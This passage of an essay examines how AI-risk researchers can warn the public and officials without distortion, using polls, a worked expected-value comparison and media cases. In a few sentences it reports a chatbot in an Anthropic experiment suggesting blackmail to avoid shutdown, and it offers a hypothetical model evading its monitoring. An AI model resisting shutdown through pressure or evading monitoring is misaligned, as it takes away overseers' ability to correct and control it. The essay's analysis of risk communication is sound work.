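Starting with an official usually leaves a researcher more options. If the official does nothing, the researcher can still call a reporter, but can't make the information confidential again after giving it to the press. The exception is when the danger is so close that waiting months for a reply would make the warning useless.

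### What distortion costs

A false alarm can cost people money even if nobody passes a law. Rozen reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after company leaders called for slower development. Nobody could tell that day whether the danger was real. If the fear behind such a fall later proves groundless, investors and workers will have lost money for nothing, but if the danger is real, the loss may be worth accepting for the sake of caution.

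Some people also seem to have heard something more extreme than most researchers are saying. In a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans taken a week after the warnings, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Yudkowsky agrees, but Hinton and Hubinger put the chance nearer 10%. The poll can't show that headlines caused the difference, and some respondents may have chosen the most dramatic answer. Still, someone who thinks extinction is almost certain may see no point in testing models or training regulators.

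Warnings can also damage the speaker's credibility. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine themselves, so Coxon had lost credibility with at least one influential listener before any predicted date had passed.

More predicted dates are approaching. Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In November, Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. The magazine called a date that early an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

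Suppose that by "a reasonable chance" Christiano meant 10%, and that a sceptic puts the same risk at 0.1%. Christiano then gives a 90% chance of six months passing without a disaster, and the sceptic gives 99.9%. If no disaster happens, the result favours the sceptic by about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. But a reader who remembers only "disaster within six months" will think Christiano was plainly wrong and may ignore his next warning.

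Fear of AI may also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Publicity hasn't obviously driven conservatives away, but almost all the growth in worry was among liberals. Another YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

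Other evidence suggests the division is still shallow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship, and in the Politico poll 17% of each side thought destruction almost certain. The two sides differed more over the remedy, with 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanting a pause. Trump's enthusiasm for fast AI development, rather than the researchers' publicity, could explain much of that gap. Still, a division over remedies is a serious obstacle in Congress, where most laws need votes from both parties.

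The worst possible outcome is violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

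If the account is the suspect's, that post suggests he knew the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. By itself, it does not establish why anybody attacked the house, or that the book or a newspaper article persuaded them to. Many people have read the same warnings without hurting anyone, and Lehane had an interest in blaming his company's critics. Still, it is plausible that an unstable person would find violence easier to justify after reading that one man's company is certain to kill their family and that nothing lawful can stop it. A conditional estimate and a list of lawful remedies give that person less of an excuse, which is a reason to keep them in, though nobody has tested whether they prevent attacks.

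### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a researcher believes her company's next model needs outside testing before release. She can tell a newspaper or a regulator. She values the right action at 100 points and subtracts the harm she expects if people misread her.

| | Newspaper | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching someone who can act | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that the claim arrives intact | 40% | 90% |
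| Chance that this person then acts | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of all three | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Expected benefit | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Expected harm from misreading | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Net value | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The newspaper wins, because public pressure makes action more likely and almost everyone who matters will hear about the story. But if the chance that her claim arrives intact falls from 40% to 30%, the newspaper's expected benefit drops to

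0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 5.4.

Subtracting the harm leaves her with 3.4 points, which makes the regulator narrowly better. In practice the harm would probably rise too, since more people would misread her, so the ranking would reverse even sooner.

Because she multiplies the three chances, cutting the newspaper's reach or its chance of producing action by a quarter would have the same effect. But she can be fairly sure of a big story's reach, and she can do little about how politicians respond. She can most easily change the accuracy, by writing the warning differently. If the regulator's chance of acting rose from 8% to 12%, the regulator would become the better channel, by 5.3 points to 5.2.

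She could also go to the regulator first and to the newspaper only if nothing happens. If her story loses no value during the delay and the regulator's silence doesn't affect the newspaper's chances, the combined value is 3.5 points plus 96.4% of 5.2, or about 8.5. The story does lose value if a model is about to come out, but this order still beats going straight to the newspaper as long as the story keeps about a third of its value.

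The calculation is too simple, because a claim is rarely either intact or ruined. A senator who remembers 10% as 20% may still vote for the same testing law, but one who mistakes a risk from future systems for a danger from today's chatbots could vote for the wrong law. A researcher should therefore ask which details would change what her listener does, and protect those first.

### Being effective and being honest

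The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said scientists must include "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also want to prevent disasters, which takes public support and media coverage, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. He said each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

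Critics, including a Detroit News editorial that November, quoted the passage without its last sentence, which made Schneider seem to recommend giving up some honesty for effect. The cut is an example of the distortion he was talking about. But even with the sentence restored, he had still said that scientists had to play down their doubts to get coverage. He later recommended backing up short public statements with longer articles and books that included the caveats.

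Longer documents help those who read them, but Hubinger's follow-up shows that few reporters may do so. A short statement should therefore be true on its own. A speaker can leave out the mathematics, the history and the mechanism if listeners who later learned them would still think they had understood the claim, but not a condition whose omission would make them feel misled. The 2023 statement was an acceptable simplification by this standard because its modest claim about priorities was accurate without any unstated condition.

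Ladish sometimes tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." The sentence leaves out nearly everything, but his listeners usually ask, and he can explain the rest as they talk. If the same words ran as a headline, most readers would get no further explanation.

Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment is a harder case. He first used the word "blackmail" in the title, because a chatbot in the experiment suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown, and hardly anyone watched. After he replaced it with "murder", based on a detail further down in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. Spartz could defend the title because the paper included that detail. But a viewer who thought a chatbot had tried to murder somebody outside a test would be badly mistaken, partly because of the title.

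Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone and someone equally convinced that slowing AI will cause millions of deaths by delaying cures could both argue that a little exaggeration is justified to save lives. If both exaggerate, the public has no reliable way to decide between them. Playing down a sincere fear, as Coxon said many executives do, misleads people just as much.

### Practices that reduce distortion

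A researcher can put the number, its condition and the outcome in one sentence. The invented researcher from the first section, who resigned, could write, "If companies build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, I see a 5–20% chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050." An editor can still drop part of this, but only by cutting within the sentence. Many reports used Hubinger's estimate without the separate reassurance about present models, which supports keeping the parts together. The British study of health press releases also supports this, though it comes from another field.

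She should give the range in figures, because in the experiments on reporting uncertainty, vague wording reduced trust more than figures did. If she also wants to say that nobody really knows, she can explain what the range is based on.

A researcher who forecasts a date should give its probability and say whether it is the most likely year or the median. She should also publish her earlier forecasts and say what would change her mind. This information should appear next to the forecast from the first day, because the AI Futures Project's old medians were not prominent enough to prevent misleading headlines.

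Researchers should separate what they have seen from what they infer. "Our model evaded its monitoring in 12 of 100 tests" is a claim an official can investigate. "Future models could kill us all" may follow from it, but only with further assumptions. Critics of Coxon complained that he gave them nothing specific to check, and METR's report got more careful coverage than his post. One comparison can't prove that the evidence caused the difference, especially as METR's findings were also less frightening. When the evidence is confidential, researchers can give a regulator the full version and the press a summary.

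It also helps to name the action the warning is meant to support, and any popular remedy the speaker thinks won't work. Otherwise politicians will choose the action for her, as Lieu did with Coxon's post. The experiment with the fictional Dr Wilson suggests that recommending a policy needn't damage a scientist's credibility, though recommending a very controversial one may.

Finally, the researcher should ask the reporter to read back any quotations and numbers before publication, and have a one-line correction ready in case the headline is wrong. Editors may refuse to allow the read-back, and corrections often fail. Hinton's fame helped his correction about Google spread, but it was also short enough for a reporter to paste into the story.
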